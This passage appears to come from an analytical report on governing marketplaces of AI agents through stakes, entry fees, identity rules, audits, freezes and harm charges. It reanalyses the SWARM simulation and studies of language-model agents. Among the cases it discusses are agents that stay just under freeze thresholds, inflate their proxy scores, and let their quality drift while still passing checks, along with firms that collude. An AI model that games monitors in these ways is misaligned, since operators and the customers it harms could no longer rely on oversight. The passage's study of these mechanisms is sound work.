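A stake makes up for an identity that is easy to replace, because the agent loses the money whatever name it uses next. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) show why a stake may matter most for agents with good reputations. In their model, an agent can keep earning fees or run off with the money customers have entrusted to it and start again. A better reputation attracts more money, which increases both future fees and the amount the agent can steal.

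In one of their examples, an agent earns 6 cents on each dollar it handles and could steal 70 cents of it. It values income in the next period at 90% of income today, so a permanent stream of fees is worth 0.06 / (1 − 0.9), or 60 cents. Stealing therefore pays more than honest work, and the temptation grows as the agent's reputation improves. If the agent must stake 20 cents per dollar, which costs it 3% per period in lost returns, honest work is worth 54 cents. Stealing then nets only 50 cents because the agent loses its stake. Honest work becomes more profitable than stealing once the stake exceeds about 14 cents.

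This calculation uses illustrative numbers, assumes that reputation changes very slowly, and leaves out the small value of starting again. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that an operator should raise the stake as an agent handles more money, even if the agent's record is perfect.

Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake never increases an honest agent's effort and can reduce it, because tying up money makes additional business less profitable. Paying interest on stakes would reduce this problem. Their model leaves out the risk that an honest agent is wrongly found at fault and loses its stake.

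An honest agent eventually gets its deposit back, so locking up $40 for a year costs about $4 at 10% interest. Deposits mainly exclude owners who are short of cash. At $40 per job, an owner with 50 jobs awaiting audit would need $2,000, which is trivial for a large firm but may be impossible for a student with one good translation agent.

### Entry fees

An entry fee doesn't require anyone to judge whether an agent has cheated. Friedman and Resnick see this as an advantage over deposits, which need a central authority that people may not trust. However, honest newcomers don't get an entry fee back, and a single fee rarely suits everyone.

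In their example, rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. With 10% turnover, a player stays for ten rounds on average and can expect to gain at most 10. To deter a rich player from cheating for a gain of 1, the fee has to be at least 1 / (0.9 × 0.01), or about 111. No poor player would pay more than 10, so any fee that poor players accept is too low to deter rich ones from cheating.

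In the example market, raising the price of an identity from $5 to $40 cuts the required audit rate from 28% to 16%, which saves about $12 per 100 trades, but it can also keep out honest newcomers. A newcomer who expects to make ten honest trades with an average gain of $5, and to keep half of that gain, would earn $25, so it won't pay $40 to enter. If nobody else does the work, $50 of gains are lost, as much as the operator saves on about 400 trades. A high fee is therefore a bad choice for a marketplace where many people want to try an agent once or twice.

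### Identities tied to a legal owner

Tying each agent to a verified legal owner, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, deals with copying more directly. They would extend the rule to agents that other agents create, so a thousand copies would lead back to one owner. An operator could then ban that owner, or a victim could sue them.

This excludes people without accepted documents and people in countries where the operator can't check them. It also deters those with a good reason for privacy, such as a patient whose agent is buying advice about a stigmatised illness. Determined cheats may borrow someone else's identity or set up a company for each fraud. And as *Anduin* points out, a credential proves who someone is but not the quality of the service.

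A lasting name is also of little use if its reputation survives a fraud. In simulations by Gatta and colleagues, agents generally had less reason to cheat if they had to start again from almost nothing than if they kept their old name with a somewhat lower score. A proven fraud should therefore lower an agent's score much more than one bad rating among a thousand would.

Friedman and Resnick suggest a compromise in which each person gets one permanent pseudonym per community. They explain the cryptography with an analogy. The applicant writes a new name on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. An intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies that signature onto the sheet. She can then prove that her pseudonym is her only one, but the intermediary never learns what it is.

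For agents, the operator would issue one pseudonym per owner and list all of that owner's agents under it. This protects privacy, but it still excludes people who can't prove their identity to the intermediary, and a victim can't sue a pseudonym.

### One error punished several times

When the levers are combined, a single false finding can also bring several penalties at once. An honest agent can lose its $40 stake, $20 of reputation and another $20 from a freeze. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a rapid, automatic response to a breach of trust that could revoke the agent's credentials, freeze its stake and flag its entire trading history for review. That makes sense for a thief who would otherwise disappear with the money, but it would be very hard on a misjudged agent.

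If 2% of audits of honest trades wrongly find a violation, the average loss per honest trade stays at 25 cents when the operator adds the two extra penalties and cuts the audit rate from 31% to 16%. If it adds the penalties but leaves the audit rate at 31%, the average loss doubles to 50 cents.

Unlike a forfeited stake, the extra penalties can prevent useful work. For every 100 honest trades, they save $15.63 in audit costs but may cost honest agents $12.50 in earnings. If audits were wrong more than 2.5% of the time, the extra penalties would cost more than they saved. The threshold is probably somewhat higher, since rivals would take on part of the lost work.

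One false finding can also lead to another. Suppose the operator responds to a finding by auditing all of the agent's next 30 trades. An honest agent then has a 45% chance of a second false finding (1 − 0.98³⁰). If the operator bans agents after two findings, it will ban almost half of the honest agents that receive one false finding.

When identities are cheap, a wrongly punished agent can buy a new one for $5 and start again. Permanent identities remove this option for honest agents as well as cheats, so an operator that introduces them needs a better way to correct wrongful punishments.

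### Appeals and limits on punishment

Appeals can be worth their cost even if guilty agents use them too. Suppose a review costs $10, clears 90% of the innocent agents that appeal and wrongly clears 10% of the guilty ones. The detection rate drops from 80% to 72%, so the operator must audit 17.4% of trades instead of 15.6%. Per 100 honest trades, audits cost $17.36, appeals cost $3.47 and the remaining mistakes cost up to $1.39 in lost earnings. The total is about $22, compared with $28 without appeals.

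This works only if the operator delays the freeze and the lower score until the appeal is decided, because winning an appeal won't bring back customers who have already left. Until then, the operator can hold the agent's stake and its payments for new jobs. It should suspend the agent immediately only when waiting could do serious damage, as with a skill that steals passwords. A small refundable fee would discourage hopeless appeals, although it would again be hardest on owners with little money.

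An operator can also set one total penalty for each violation and count every consequence towards it. If the total is $80 and the freeze and lost reputation cost the agent $60, the operator would take only $20 of the stake. This matters because the same week-long freeze may cost a small translation agent $20 and a busy data agent $2,000.

Punishments can be short when identities last. In Friedman and Resnick's model with permanent names, one round of punishment is enough to deter cheating. If players make mistakes 2% of the time, the community still keeps at least 96% of its possible gains. Real marketplaces need longer penalties when they catch only some cheating, but a finding that has already led to a penalty shouldn't trigger another by itself.

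Agents that ignore penalties should be an exception, since only removal stops them. Before banning an agent for repeated violations, the operator should confirm that the findings come from different trades and, where possible, different kinds of checks. Otherwise, one faulty test could make an honest agent look like a habitual cheat.

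## All four levers in one simulation

SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems) runs taxes, agent freezes, reputation decay and random audits in the same simulated market. Aiersilan and Savitt, who presented it in April 2026, report that strict settings cut welfare by 40% without lowering the harm rate. They publish enough numbers to roughly check this result, which is worth doing because the way they calculate welfare can change which settings look best.

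### How SWARM scores a trade

After each trade, the software combines four signals: progress on the task, how often the work needed redoing, how often a verifier rejected it, and how much the other party engaged. Progress has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. The result is a proxy score *v* between −1 and 1, which SWARM converts into an estimated probability that the trade is beneficial:

*p* = σ(2*v*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*v*)).

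A score of 0 gives *p* = 0.5, and a score of 0.5 gives *p* = 0.73. Aiersilan and Savitt call *p* a soft label because it is a probability rather than a verdict of good or bad. The harm rate, as before, is the average of 1 − *p*.

Even a perfect score gives a *p* of only 0.881, so no trade can have a harm rate below 0.119. Honest agents average 0.742, so a market of only honest agents would have a harm rate of about 0.258. The baseline market's rate is 0.300, so removing every bad agent would lower it by only about 0.04. SWARM's project page treats anything above 0.3 as a sign of serious problems.

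These levels depend heavily on the weights. With equal weights on all four signals, honest agents have a harm rate of 0.319, and with a weight of 0.8 on progress it is 0.135. That range is about five times the largest difference between any two settings of a lever in SWARM. Honest agents still score far above adversarial ones under all the weights tested, as Aiersilan and Savitt point out, but a fixed freeze threshold depends on the level as well as the ranking. (The same test gives adversarial agents an average *p* of 0.098 with the default weights. The formula can't produce a value below 0.119, so the published formula and averages don't fully match.)

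An agent can also get a good score without doing good work. For example, it could make no progress on a task but get the best possible marks for rework and engagement and a neutral mark from the verifier. If the best mark counts as 1, its proxy score is 0.4 and its *p* is 0.69. Its harm rate would be 0.31, so a freeze threshold of 0.35 would not stop it. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that the conversion from signals to probabilities still needs calibrating against human judgments.

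SWARM has seven types of agent. Honest agents usually make good progress, while opportunistic agents do variable work and ignore harm to others. Deceptive agents inflate their signals, and adversarial agents try to do as much damage as possible. Adaptive adversarial agents behave well after a freeze until their scores recover. Cautious agents deal only with partners that have a clean history, and threshold dancers try to stay just inside the freeze limit. In the main experiments, most of these agents follow fixed scripts, so they don't weigh the gain from cheating against a tax or the risk of an audit.

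### What counts as welfare

A beneficial trade creates a surplus *s*⁺ for its two parties, and a bad one costs them *s*⁻. A bad trade also does harm *h* to outsiders. The expected surplus and the expected harm are therefore

*S* = *p* × *s*⁺ − (1 − *p*) × *s*⁻ and *E* = (1 − *p*) × *h*.

The agent that starts the trade earns

θ*S* − τ − *C*ₐ − ρₐ*E* + *w* × *r*ₐ,

where θ is its share of the surplus, τ the price it pays, *C*ₐ its taxes and penalties, ρₐ the share of the harm it has to pay for, *r*ₐ its reputation and *w* the weight on reputation. The other agent, *b*, gets the rest of the surplus and receives the price. Adding the two payoffs gives

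welfare per trade = *S* − (*C*ₐ + *C*_b) − (ρₐ + ρ_b)*E* + *w*(*r*ₐ + *r*_b).

The price cancels out, as it should, but taxes don't, because nobody in the simulation is credited with the revenue. Harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that the agents pay for it. Reputation counts as income, on top of any trade it brings in.

In the baseline scenario, *s*⁺ is 2, *s*⁻ is 1 and *h* is 2. A trade with *p* = 0.7 is worth 1.1 to its parties and harms outsiders by 0.6, so it adds 0.5 to welfare. A trade with *p* = 0.5 is worth 0.5 to its parties and harms outsiders by 1, so it lowers welfare by 0.5. If neither party pays for the harm, SWARM records these trades as gains of 1.1 and 0.5. A trade benefits its parties whenever *p* is above one third, but it raises welfare only when *p* is above 0.6.

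### Charging agents for harm

In Aiersilan and Savitt's simulation, welfare falls from +262 to −67 as ρ, the share of harm charged to agents, rises from 0 to 1. They conclude that charging agents for the full harm makes the market unsustainable.

| ρ | Harm rate | Reported welfare | Times harm is counted if both parties pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.315 | 262 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.315 | 229 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.315 | 163 | 0.6 |
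| 0.5 | 0.315 | 97 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.315 | 31 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.315 | −68 | 2 |

Welfare falls by a nearly constant 33 for every 0.1 increase in ρ. The harm rate and its spread across runs are the same to four decimal places in every row. Evidently the agents made the same trades each time, and ρ changed only how welfare was calculated.

The last column depends on whether ρ applies to one party or to both, and the published figures suggest both. With a harm rate of 0.315 and *h* = 2, the average trade does 0.63 of harm to outsiders. If each party is charged for all of it, raising ρ from 0 to 1 takes 1.26 from each trade, so a total fall of 330 implies about 260 trades. With the baseline surplus values, those trades would be worth about 275 to their parties, close to the reported 262. A 5% tax, which several scenarios have, would explain the gap. If only one party were charged, the same fall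 would require about 520 trades, worth about 550, which is more than twice the reported figure.

So the charge almost certainly applies to both parties, and harm is counted exactly once only in the row with ρ = 0.5. If harm is counted once, welfare is about 97 in all six rows, because the trades and the harm are the same in each. The negative figure at ρ = 1 comes from counting the harm twice.

A corrective tax charges for harm once, which would still leave the average trade worth about 0.43 to its parties. These figures therefore don't suggest that such a tax would destroy the market. They can't show its benefits either, because the agents keep making harmful trades even after the tax makes those trades unprofitable.

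SWARM's project page seems to use the same accounting, because it describes ρ of 0.5 or more as full pricing of harm. It also reports a "purity paradox", in which populations with 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than entirely honest ones. The page calls this a measurement artefact that disappears once ρ reaches 0.5. This would make sense if the less honest populations traded more, because at a low ρ each bad trade adds its private surplus to welfare but subtracts very little of its harm.

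### The 40% loss under strict rules

Aiersilan and Savitt ran seven scenarios five times each, using a different random seed each time. Besides the baseline and strict governance, the scenarios cover adaptive governance, an adversarial "red team", threshold dancers, collusion detection and a sweep across degrees of misalignment. Four of the seven scenarios met all their success criteria in every run, one did so in three of its five runs, and two never did.

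The baseline has no tax and no freeze. The strict scenario has a 10% tax, freezes agents at a harm rate of 0.35, and uses audits and reputation decay. Both have a harm rate of 0.300, but reported welfare is 40% lower under the strict rules, at 109 compared with 181 in the baseline.

The comparison is flawed because the two scenarios value trades differently. Under strict rules *s*⁺ is 2.5, *s*⁻ is 1.5 and *h* is 3, so the average trade is worth more to its parties and does more harm to outsiders. The results therefore mix the effects of the rules with those of the payoffs.

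The payoff equations allow a rough correction to reported welfare. The project page describes the tax as a percentage of payoffs, so dividing reported welfare by one minus the tax rate adds the revenue back. Dividing the result by the average surplus per trade gives the approximate number of trades, which can be used to estimate the harm to outsiders. These estimates assume that agents pay for none of the harm in these scenarios and that penalties and reputation add or subtract little.

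| Scenario | Harm rate | Reported welfare | Estimated trades | Estimated harm to outsiders | Estimated welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.300 | 181 | 165 | 99 | 82 |
| Strict governance | 0.300 | 109 | 93 | 83 | 37 |
| Threshold dancers | 0.353 | 355 | 397 | 280 | 93 |

Strict governance still looks worse than the baseline. If its 93 trades had the baseline's payoffs, they would be worth about 46, or 44% less than the baseline's 82. The headline figure is therefore about the right size but mainly reflects lost trade. The average trade in this market raises welfare, so blocking good and bad trades in equal proportion lowers it.

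The claim that strict rules don't improve safety applies only to the harm rate. With the baseline's payoffs, total harm would fall from 99 to about 56 because there are fewer trades.

In the red-team scenario, the safety mechanisms eventually shut the market down, and the later periods have no trades. The harm rate is 0.308, close to the baseline, but it averages only accepted trades and so can't reflect the shutdown. The reported welfare of 110 does reflect it. SWARM's package description puts the tipping point between 37.5% and 50% adversarial agents and says that tuning the rules delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

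### One lever at a time

Aiersilan and Savitt also varied each lever separately. A 10% tax, a freeze threshold of 0.35 and an audit rate of 25% each give exactly the strict scenario's result, so the experiments seem to start from that scenario and change one setting while the other levers stay on. This design avoids the problem of different payoffs.

| Lever | Setting | Harm rate | Reported welfare |
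|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | 0% | 0.294 | 136 |
| | 10% | 0.300 | 109 |
| | 30% | 0.313 | 72 |
| Random audits | 0% | 0.299 | 112 |
| | 25% | 0.300 | 109 |
| | 50% | 0.300 | 107 |
| Retention factor λ | 1.00 | 0.292 | 118 |
| | 0.90 | 0.299 | 110 |
| | 0.70 | 0.303 | 108 |

Removing the tax raises reported welfare by 28, removing audits raises it by 3, and removing reputation decay raises it by 9. Relaxing the freeze threshold to 0.80 raises it by 38. These gains add up to about 79, close to the gap of 73 between the strict scenario and the baseline. The match may be partly coincidence, since the levers can affect each other and the payoffs differ, but it suggests that the tax and the freeze account for most of the reported loss.

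The tax may not be "a pure deadweight loss", as Aiersilan and Savitt call it. If the 30% tax is a percentage of payoffs, the agents had a combined payoff of about 103 before paying it. About 31 points of the 64-point fall in reported welfare would then be revenue that the operator could spend or return, and the other 33 would be a real loss.

The problem is clearer in a companion experiment with a 15% tax, where welfare fell from 165.1 to 140.0. Aiersilan and Savitt attribute the fall to less trading, but the tax payments alone are enough to explain it, since 85% of 165.1 is 140.3.

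In the main experiment, trading seems to have declined, from about 103 trades without the tax to 83 at 30%. Lower payoffs may have left some agents with less to spend. The harm rate also rose from 0.294 to 0.313, which is too large a change to be chance across five runs per setting. The selection effect of a flat charge would also raise the harm rate, though here too the agents' scripts may be responsible. When harm to outsiders is counted once and the revenue is returned, welfare falls from about 46 to 26, so the tax is still a bad policy in this market.

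The results barely change with the audit rate. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that deterrence may already be complete at low audit rates, or that the penalties are too small. The first explanation doesn't fit the data, because the harm rate is just as low with no audits. Larger penalties wouldn't help much if the agents never compare the penalty with the gain from cheating. An operator therefore can't conclude from this experiment that audits fail to deter cheating. Any penalties that agents paid also count as lost welfare, so part of the small fall in welfare from 112 to 107 may be a transfer.

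A fairer test would vary the audit rate in a market where agents cheat only when it pays.

Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that reputation decay lowers welfare because forgetting old reputation demotivates cooperative agents, but the agents are scripted and have no motivation. A simpler explanation is that reputation in SWARM is a running total that goes directly into payoffs, so decay lowers reported welfare even if every trade stays the same, provided most agents have positive reputations. For example, if an agent gains one point in each of 20 periods, its reputation summed over those periods is 210 with no decay but only 59 at λ = 0.70.

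That doesn't explain why the harm rate also rises from 0.292 to 0.303. The cause might be that decay erases bad marks along with good ones, so cautious agents become less able to recognise bad partners. Worse trades are worth less to their parties, which would account for about 4 of the 10 points of lost welfare. With five runs per setting, such a small increase in the harm rate is at most weak evidence of a real effect.

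### The freeze threshold

The freeze is the only lever that clearly lowers the harm rate at some settings. Correcting the welfare figures changes which setting looks best.

| Freeze threshold | Harm rate | Reported welfare | Estimated trades | Estimated harm to outsiders | Estimated welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 | 37 | 37 | 6 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 | 93 | 83 | 37 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 | 137 | 136 | 23 |
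| 0.65 or 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 | 137 | 134 | 29 |

A threshold of 0.20 fails badly because it is below honest agents' average harm rate of 0.258, so the breaker freezes them for normal work. Trade nearly stops, and the few remaining trades are worse than average. This is an extreme case of the false-alarm problem, because observing an honest agent for longer makes the mistaken freeze more certain.

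A threshold of 0.35 lies above the honest average but still catches many bad agents. Aiersilan and Savitt call it a compromise that combines moderate welfare with a low harm rate, since reported welfare is higher at 0.50 and above. But the reported figures leave out the harm from the trades that raise welfare at those looser settings. If harm is counted once, 0.35 is best on both welfare and harm rate.

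Its success is partly due to the choice of payoffs. With *s*⁺ = 2.5, *s*⁻ = 1.5 and *h* = 3, an agent's average trade lowers welfare when the agent's harm rate exceeds 2.5/7, or about 0.357, so a threshold of 0.35 removes almost exactly the agents who do more harm than good. An operator with believable estimates of the gains and the harm could use the same formula to choose a starting threshold.

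The estimated advantage of 0.35 over a threshold of 0.80 is only 8 points, and some of that could be chance. Aiersilan and Savitt tested no thresholds between 0.20 and 0.35 or between 0.35 and 0.50, so the best threshold could be well above or below 0.35. It would also depend on the weights in the proxy score. With equal weights, honest agents have a harm rate of 0.319, and many of them would cross 0.35 in an unlucky week.

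The results at 0.65 and 0.80 are identical, so the two settings must have frozen the same agents or none at all.

### Agents that stay near the limit

In the scenario with threshold dancers, reported welfare is 355, the highest of any scenario and almost twice the baseline. Every run fails the success criteria because the harm rate, at 0.353, is too high. After subtracting harm to outsiders, welfare is only about 13% above the baseline, while total harm is nearly three times the baseline level.

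Aiersilan and Savitt use this scenario as evidence that agents exploit fixed limits. They describe the agents as operating just below a freeze threshold of about 0.35. But the published configuration sets the threshold at 0.80 for this scenario and uses 0.35 for the strict scenario.

An agent that stayed just below 0.80 would have a much higher harm rate than 0.353, but that figure is an average over the whole market and doesn't isolate the dancers' behavior. For example, the average would be about the same if honest agents made 82% of the trades at a harm rate of 0.258 and dancers made the other 18% at 0.80. The scenario shows that a market with a very loose threshold can have a lot of harmful trade. Whether agents would gather just under a limit of 0.35 is untested, though plausible.

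A companion case study gives better evidence of gradual cheating. A simulated agent built up a good record, then let its quality drift, and finally did poor work. Over 579 trades it cut its costs by 98% and still passed every pass-or-fail test, such as the one for acceptance rate. Measures based on *p*, including the trend in its harm rate and the variation in its quality, all flagged the decline. An operator could likewise watch for a falling score as well as a low one. However, a study of one simulated agent can't show how often this would raise false alarms about honest agents, which have bad spells too.

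### Agents that can respond

Another companion experiment dropped the assumption that matters most for a corrective charge, that acceptance thresholds are fixed. It used Mesa, a toolkit for simulating populations of agents, and combined a charge for harm with an adaptive threshold, so the minimum quality required for a trade could change. At ρ = 1, the harm rate was 34% lower and welfare was 137% higher than with fixed thresholds.

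The argument for a corrective tax predicts this direction. Aiersilan and Savitt also report that welfare recovers when agents learn to improve their work after a rejection, and they attribute the collapse in the main experiment to agents' inability to respond. That inability explains the constant harm rate, but the negative welfare figure also depends on counting harm twice.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. If the Mesa run used the same payoff equations, both harm and any reduction in it counted twice at ρ = 1. A percentage change also means little when the starting figure is near zero or negative. From the main experiment's starting point of −67.5, a 137% gain would bring welfare to only about 25.

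If the harm rate started near the main experiment's 0.315, a 34% cut would bring it to about 0.21. Honest agents average 0.258, so filtering out bad agents couldn't lower the rate that far on its own. Either the agents improved their work, or the market also turned away a lot of honest work. A real operator would need to know which, because in the second case honest sellers would lose sales.

### Language-model agents in SWARM

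Aiersilan and Savitt also tried SWARM on language models, with small samples because of the cost. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, made 305 proposals, eight times as many as the scripted agents made. Their average *p* was 0.752, and their average payoff nearly matched the scripted agents' (0.544 against 0.551). The software can therefore score conversations between language models. But similar averages don't mean that these agents would react to a tax or an audit as scripted ones do.

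In a market with deceptive agents, GPT-4o Mini rejected about 73 of 80 possible trades. Aiersilan and Savitt interpret this as adverse selection, in which sensible agents avoid a market where many others cheat. The model could also be cautious and reject most offers in any market. Running it in an honest market would help separate the two explanations.

In a third experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took part in 54 episodes, some with instructions meant to make them behave badly. None of 19 statistical comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. With so few episodes, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

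The same experiment exposed a fault in the scoring. Agents explicitly instructed to be safe had slightly higher harm rates than the others because the software scored their cautious language as less cooperative. An operator that froze agents based on such a score could penalise those that stop to ask whether a deal is legitimate.

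## Rules tested on markets of language-model agents

SWARM couldn't show whether penalties deter cheating because its agents were scripted. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 put language models into games and simulated markets instead. The arguments for corrective taxes and audits assume that agents weigh gains against costs, which language models may or may not do.

### Selfish play without enforcement

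In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent got 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. When all seven are in one group, a contributed token brings the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.23 to the contributor, so an agent maximizes its own tokens by contributing nothing.

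Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, contributed 5.4. The other reasoning models averaged 9 to 13 tokens, fewer than any ordinary model, though two of them had only one run each.

Agents could also join a group whose members rewarded or punished each other. People in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the reverse. Favoring rewards wastes fewer tokens in this game, because a reward moves one token from giver to receiver, while a punishment takes a total of four tokens from the two players involved.

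The gap in cooperation between reasoning and ordinary models seems to have closed. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games that reward selfish play. The newer models almost always played selfishly, with or without reasoning, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

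Part of this change may come from the instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left the aim of the game open. But an owner who wants an agent to make money will probably also tell it to maximise its own gains.

### Payments and promises in simple games

One of the four games is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Tewolde and colleagues added rules to the games and measured how much of the gain from cooperation the models achieved. On their scale, 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

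| Rule | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partner each round, with a record of its past moves and its past partners' moves | 0.23 |
| New partner each round, with a record of its past moves only | 0.32 |
| Same partner each round | 0.59 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on what each player does | 0.80 |

The contracts are the closest thing here to a corrective tax. Suppose two players agree that a lone defector will give the other 2 points, the amount the victim loses from the defection. The defector then ends up with 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The high score for contracts suggests that language models respond to a charge on a harmful action if they know about it beforehand and can't avoid it.

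The models responded less sensibly to reputation. In theory, a higher chance of another round should increase cooperation, because a good record is worth more to a player that expects many more rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, it reduced cooperation instead. Across the games, models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history.

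Tewolde and colleagues found that showing fewer past rounds helped slightly, which mildly supports reputation decay. However, they compared only two, three and four rounds, and fewer rounds may have helped just because models handle long histories badly.

Weaker models caused much of the shortfall in cooperation. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best move but chose at random to stay unpredictable. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most, cooperation rose to nearly 100% under repeated play, mediation and contracts.

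### A barter market under eight sets of rules

Agents have more ways to cheat and to protect themselves in a marketplace than in a two-player game. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent makes one of three goods and needs the other two. A unit costs 1 to make and is worth 3 to an agent that needs it, so when two agents swap one unit each, both gain 2.

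An agent can accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Under its instructions, it has no obligation to cooperate and its only goal is its own utility. It trades with seven to nine neighbours, sees its full history with each of them, and can send private and public messages. Stored goods lose a fifth of their quantity each round, so agents have to keep trading.

These 18 agents were the only ones in the market for the first 50 of 200 rounds. Ng and Shen then added scripted agents that always took goods without delivering: four at round 51, four more at round 101 and eight at round 151. By the end, 16 of the 34 agents were scripted. Ng and Shen call the original 18 "honest", although the rules did not stop them from cheating too.

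Two of the eight conditions resemble levers in this report's sense:

- Monitoring works like a graded agent freeze. Software watches for four warning signs, such as cheating in more than 40% of trades over five rounds. It first warns the agent, then fines it 2, 4 and 6 units of utility, and finally suspends it for three rounds.
- A public score is a moving average of an agent's trades with a retention factor of 0.9.

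Under a third rule, a victim can pay 1 to file a complaint. If the market's record confirms the defection, the offender pays 5 and the victim receives 3. Unlike a random audit, this rule takes effect only if the victim notices the cheating and files a complaint. Under "costly sanctions", any agent can spend 1 to reduce another agent's utility by 3. The remaining rules let agents sign contracts, change their neighbours, or hand a trade to a mediator.

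Ng and Shen did not test a transaction tax or a random audit. An audit would have revealed nothing new in this market, because the software detects every defection.

The next table gives the average utility of the 18 honest agents, added up over the rounds.

| Rule | Rounds 1–50, no fixed defectors | Rounds 151–200, 16 fixed defectors | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal rule | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
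| Monitoring with fines and suspension | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Public score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints with a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Choice of neighbours | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |

The first 50 rounds give a rough estimate of how each rule affects utility in an honest market. Compared with no formal rule, monitoring made no difference, the public score lowered utility by 11%, complaints by 35% and costly sanctions by 41%, while mediation raised it by 13%. The last 50 rounds indicate how well each rule protected against the fixed defectors. In those rounds, monitoring raised utility by 36 units per agent and mediation by 124, but the public score, complaints and sanctions still left honest agents worse off than no rule did.

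Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so some of these gaps could be chance. Under monitoring, utility rose from 316 to 336 when the second group of defectors arrived, which is hard to explain except as noise or learning. If utility can change by 20 for no clear reason, the gain of 36 from monitoring and the initial loss of 35 from the public score are doubtful. The results for mediation, complaints and sanctions are probably too large to be noise alone, but only repeated runs could confirm that.

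In the market without formal rules, agents lost only 11% of their utility even when nearly half of all traders were cheats, presumably because they remembered who had cheated them and stopped dealing with those agents. This fits the fairly good result for repeated play in *CoopEval*.

The choice of model may also have helped. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, DeepSeek-V3 contributed an average of 14.3 of its 20 tokens and always gave more than five. A market of more selfish models might need formal rules much more.

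### Guaranteed exchange compared with punishment

Mediation works like escrow. If both agents hand a trade to the mediator, it swaps the goods simultaneously, so neither can cheat. If only one does, a rule the agents voted for at the start applies, such as cancelling the trade. A defector therefore can't take anything from an agent that insists on mediation. Fines and sanctions come after the victim has lost its goods, and no penalty, however large, would have stopped Ng and Shen's fixed defectors from cheating. Their market is therefore a poor test of whether penalties deter cheating, though it is a fair test of whether a rule protects victims.

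Agents used the mediator for 58% of trades. Ng and Shen partly credit mediation's benefits to its simplicity, which allowed more trades than contracts did (8,330 versus 2,717). But the market without formal rules had 12,563 trades and lower utility than the mediated one, so the number of trades can't be the main reason mediation helped. Agents may have traded larger quantities at a time because they expected less cheating, which would also explain why mediation helped before any fixed defectors arrived.

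The instructions also encouraged mediation, describing delegation as the agents' strongest tool against defection and advising them to use it with partners that had cheated before. Mediation was also free. Over the whole run, the 18 honest agents together gained about 6,250 more units of utility with mediation than with no formal rule, over some 4,800 mediated trades. A mediator could therefore have charged up to about 1.3 units of utility per trade before this advantage disappeared, assuming agents used it just as often. That is a third of what two agents gain by swapping one unit each.

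Mediation is much less useful for services whose quality is hard to see. Ng and Shen's goods are identical, so their software can verify whether an agent has delivered. The operator of a market for work such as invoice checking would still need audits.

Complaints are the clearest case of agents not behaving as the theory assumes. A truthful complaint cost 1, brought in 3 and was certain to succeed because the market's record was accurate, so a self-interested victim should always have filed one. Ng and Shen report that agents rarely complained. They attribute this to the fee and the fine for false complaints, but neither should deter a truthful victim that can calculate the payoff.

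Rare complaints can explain why the rule didn't help, but not why utility was a third lower than with no rule. Costly sanctions raise the same question. If agents left the punishing to others, as Ng and Shen say, the market should have looked much like the one without formal rules.

Heavy punishment among the agents could explain the loss. In the first 50 rounds, every unit an agent spent on a sanction cost the group 4 units, so average spending of 0.65 units per agent per round would account for the entire loss. That much punishment would be unusual for DeepSeek-V3, which gave about 20 rewards for each punishment in the public goods game. Alternatively, the threat of anonymous punishment may have made agents trade less. A count of the sanctions would help distinguish between these explanations.

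Monitoring produced a smaller benefit than mediation but spread it more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was 0.07 under monitoring and 0.22 under mediation.

Because detection was perfect, no buyer could falsely report a failure, which made monitoring look safer for honest agents than it would be in practice. Even so, a suspended agent could return already under suspicion unless the software ignores the rounds it missed. It produces nothing for three rounds, and low production for three rounds in a row is one of the warning signs.

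### Fines on agents that can change course

Ng and Shen adapted their monitoring rule from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which tested fines on agents that could respond to them. Two language models run rival firms that sell the same two goods. In each round they decide how much of each good to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises, which economists call a Cournot market. The firms can collude without communicating if each leaves one good to the other, so that neither faces much competition and their customers pay more.

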